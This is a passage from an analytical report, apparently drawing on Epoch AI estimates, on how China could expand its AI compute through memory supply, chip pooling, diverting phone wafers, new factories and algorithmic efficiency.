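| No foreign HBM and no chips with slower memory | 120,000 | 0.04% |

Doubling Chinese HBM production would add little compute because few of this year's chips use Chinese HBM. Closing foreign access would remove three times as much compute as the doubling would add. Most of the foreign memory in the 2026 estimate was already in China when the year began, so a closure would do most of its damage in 2027, when Huawei will probably have used up the stockpile. China would also lose the roughly one million H100e it rents abroad, which is more than a year of Huawei's output.

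China would also find it hard to spend 5% of its GDP on compute under fully open access. Even at $40,000 per H100e, a high price for Nvidia hardware, that sum would buy about 25 million H100e, more than the 23 million Nvidia will ship worldwide in 2026.

### How long chips and buildings take

A March budget would come too late to change much in its own year. Turning a memory wafer into a finished AI chip takes five months. Installation takes up to three more, judging by the cloud company CoreWeave's experience, as described in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only chips whose memory wafers enter production by about the end of April can be running in a data centre by December.

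China builds data centres faster than the United States, though not as fast as its reputation suggests. Satellite photographs show that Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years each, and one on its Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. At a large campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to the data-centre company VNET, Epoch AI found that five buildings took roughly a year each after the site was cleared, and that four more will probably take about two years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that in China "they can build a hospital in a weekend", while an American data centre takes about three years (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*).

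These delays matter little while chips are so scarce. Huawei's output for 2026 would fill about 11 campuses the size of Horinger, and many existing data centres have empty racks. The money in the 5% case would buy enough chips to fill about 200 such campuses. Even if China had those chips, it could not build that many campuses in a year.

### Pooling the chips China already has

Pooling is the quickest way to give one project more compute, because the chips already exist. In spring 2026 about 1.8 million H100e were inside China, by ChinaTalk's count. OpenAI alone was using roughly as much at the end of 2025, 1.7 million by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so it could have nearly 7 million by the end of 2026.

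The Chinese stock is also a mix of many chip designs. The largest group of a single modern design is about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 500,000 H100e. Nine smaller Chinese designers, each with its own software, together supplied another 200,000 H100e. The legal imports include at least six models from Nvidia and AMD. It is unclear how well engineers could keep a large cluster of smuggled chips running without service from Nvidia.

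A single training run across all these chips would probably go only as fast as the slowest chips, if it worked at all. DeepSeek couldn't get a training run to work even on Ascend chips alone. A sensible project would use the 910Cs for training, perhaps with the best Nvidia chips as a separate cluster, and use the rest to serve users.

Beijing could order companies to hand over time on their existing clusters within a month or two. Moving the chips to one site would take perhaps six months if a suitable building were ready, and one to two years if not. Either option would take computing power from the owners' customers, including companies that rent Alibaba's servers and people who use Tencent's office assistant. It would also reduce the income the owners use to buy next year's chips.

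A less visible drawback of a single national project is that it would reduce competition. China has several good AI developers that try different methods and copy what works. Under a single project, the director's mistakes would affect the whole country's effort, and the best researchers at the losing companies might leave. Beijing could avoid some of this by letting companies take turns on one very large cluster for their final training runs. The companies would keep their own teams and smaller clusters, but they would have to trust the operator with their most valuable secrets.

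### Taking wafers from phones

Giving AI first claim on SMIC's advanced wafers would by itself add little computing power, because SMIC already has capacity to spare for Ascend processors and any extra ones would sit unused until more memory was available.

The measure makes more sense if the state also takes the phones' memory and uses it for Huawei's 950PR, which needs no HBM. At the yields Epoch AI assumes, a wafer that produces about 320 phone processors would instead produce enough dies for about 25 of these AI chips, so each AI chip takes the place of about 13 phone processors. Each AI chip also needs 128 gigabytes of memory, about as much as ten or eleven high-end phones contain.

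If Huawei gave up making 20 million phones and tablets, probably more than half of the ones it makes with its own processors in a year, it could use the wafers to make about 1.5 million 950PR AI chips. On paper, these would add almost 800,000 H100e, nearly doubling Huawei's output of AI computing power. The real gain would be smaller, because the 950PR works best alongside chips with faster memory and already accounts for half of the AI chips Huawei makes.

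The first extra chips would take about eight months to reach service, and longer if Huawei's packaging partners needed more machines. Huawei would lose much of its phone business, and Chinese customers would buy phones with foreign processors or keep their old ones. Cutting phone production would yield more weak chips now but could delay better ones, because Huawei is refining LogicFolding, its circuit-stacking method, on phone chips first and needs tens of millions of phones a year to learn quickly.

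The state could also order CXMT, the main memory maker, to double the number of wafers it uses for HBM. This would divert about another 9% of the company's capacity from memory for phones and computers. Over a full year at the rate planned for the end of 2026, the extra HBM might support nearly 500,000 H100e of Huawei's chips, assuming CXMT could install enough stacking equipment and maintain its yields. Giving Huawei all of CXMT's HBM, instead of the 75% that Epoch AI assumes, would raise Huawei's output but take the memory from other Chinese designers.

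These measures would roughly double the computing power China can add. National output would otherwise be 1.1 million H100e. The phone wafers might add 800,000 and the extra HBM 500,000, while the end of the foreign stockpile and of smuggling would remove almost 400,000. The total would be about 2 million H100e in the first full year, or 9% of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. This would cost about $120 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, so even this effort would run out of chips to buy before spending reached the surge range.

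### Paying for new factories

A very large budget could make a difference mainly through new factories, but slowly. A new memory plant usually takes two or three years to build and equip, and then its engineers have to raise the yield. Money committed in 2027 would therefore affect chip supply mainly from 2029 or 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China uses 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, which would be enough for Huawei to make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030.

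Only then could China spend more than 1% of GDP a year on domestic AI hardware and get compute for the money. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the whole $60,000 cost fell at that rate, the optimistic output for 2030 would cost roughly $250 to $380 billion, or 1.3% to 1.9% of China's 2025 GDP. Chinese costs may well fall more slowly, since SMIC can't buy the best lithography machines.

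Equipment shortages could also delay the factories. Epoch AI lists eight steps in stacking chips, and export controls fully cover the tools for only one, filling the tiny vertical connections with metal. Two other steps face partial or limited controls. But a stack that fails at one step is useless, so a plant with tools for seven of the eight steps may produce nothing usable. Subsidies would also draw engineers from ordinary chipmaking and attract another round of unqualified founders like those at HSMC.

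### If better algorithms replace chips

These figures count hardware, but a better training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer chips. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in AI capabilities. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

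China already has enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the Horinger campus's 81,000 H100 equivalents ran at 40% of that speed, they could finish the run in about 36 days. At 20%, which may be more realistic with Huawei's software, they would take ten weeks.

The small gap between the two countries' models supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, performs about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a short delay for a country with a small share of the world's compute, although Chinese developers may have saved some work by training on American models' outputs.

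A threefold gain in training efficiency would make 880,000 H100e as useful for training as 2.6 million are today. This would add more training capacity than all the phone wafers and extra memory combined, without reducing phone production. It would not change the share of GDP beyond which more spending yields no more chips.

But the 10²⁶ figure makes the task look easier than it is. It describes most of the year's Claude models, and the strongest may have needed more. On the LessWrong page *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 could have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and it doesn't publish its methods. A Chinese developer whose methods were a tenth as efficient would need a year of Horinger's computing power.

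Finding those methods takes compute too. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 70 million hours on an H100 at 40% of rated speed, which costs around $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A dozen such runs would cost less than a fifth of that, so most of the money must go to experiments and to running models for customers.

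Some important ideas take little computing power to test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, a widely used way to speed up language models, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which one H100 could do in under three weeks. But the benefits of many other improvements appear only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves almost nothing in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A developer with few chips could test such a method, see no benefit and drop it.

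*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. The exponents are assumptions, but they give a sense of scale. In this model, a country with equally good researchers and a tenth of a rival's compute would progress about 35% as fast. It would need six to seven times as much research labour to keep up.

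China has many talented AI researchers, but they may become less able to make up for limited compute as AI agents, which run on chips, do a growing share of research. If agents came to do nearly all of it, a country with a tenth of the compute could also have a tenth of the research labour, and in Tadepalli's model its progress would then fall to a tenth.
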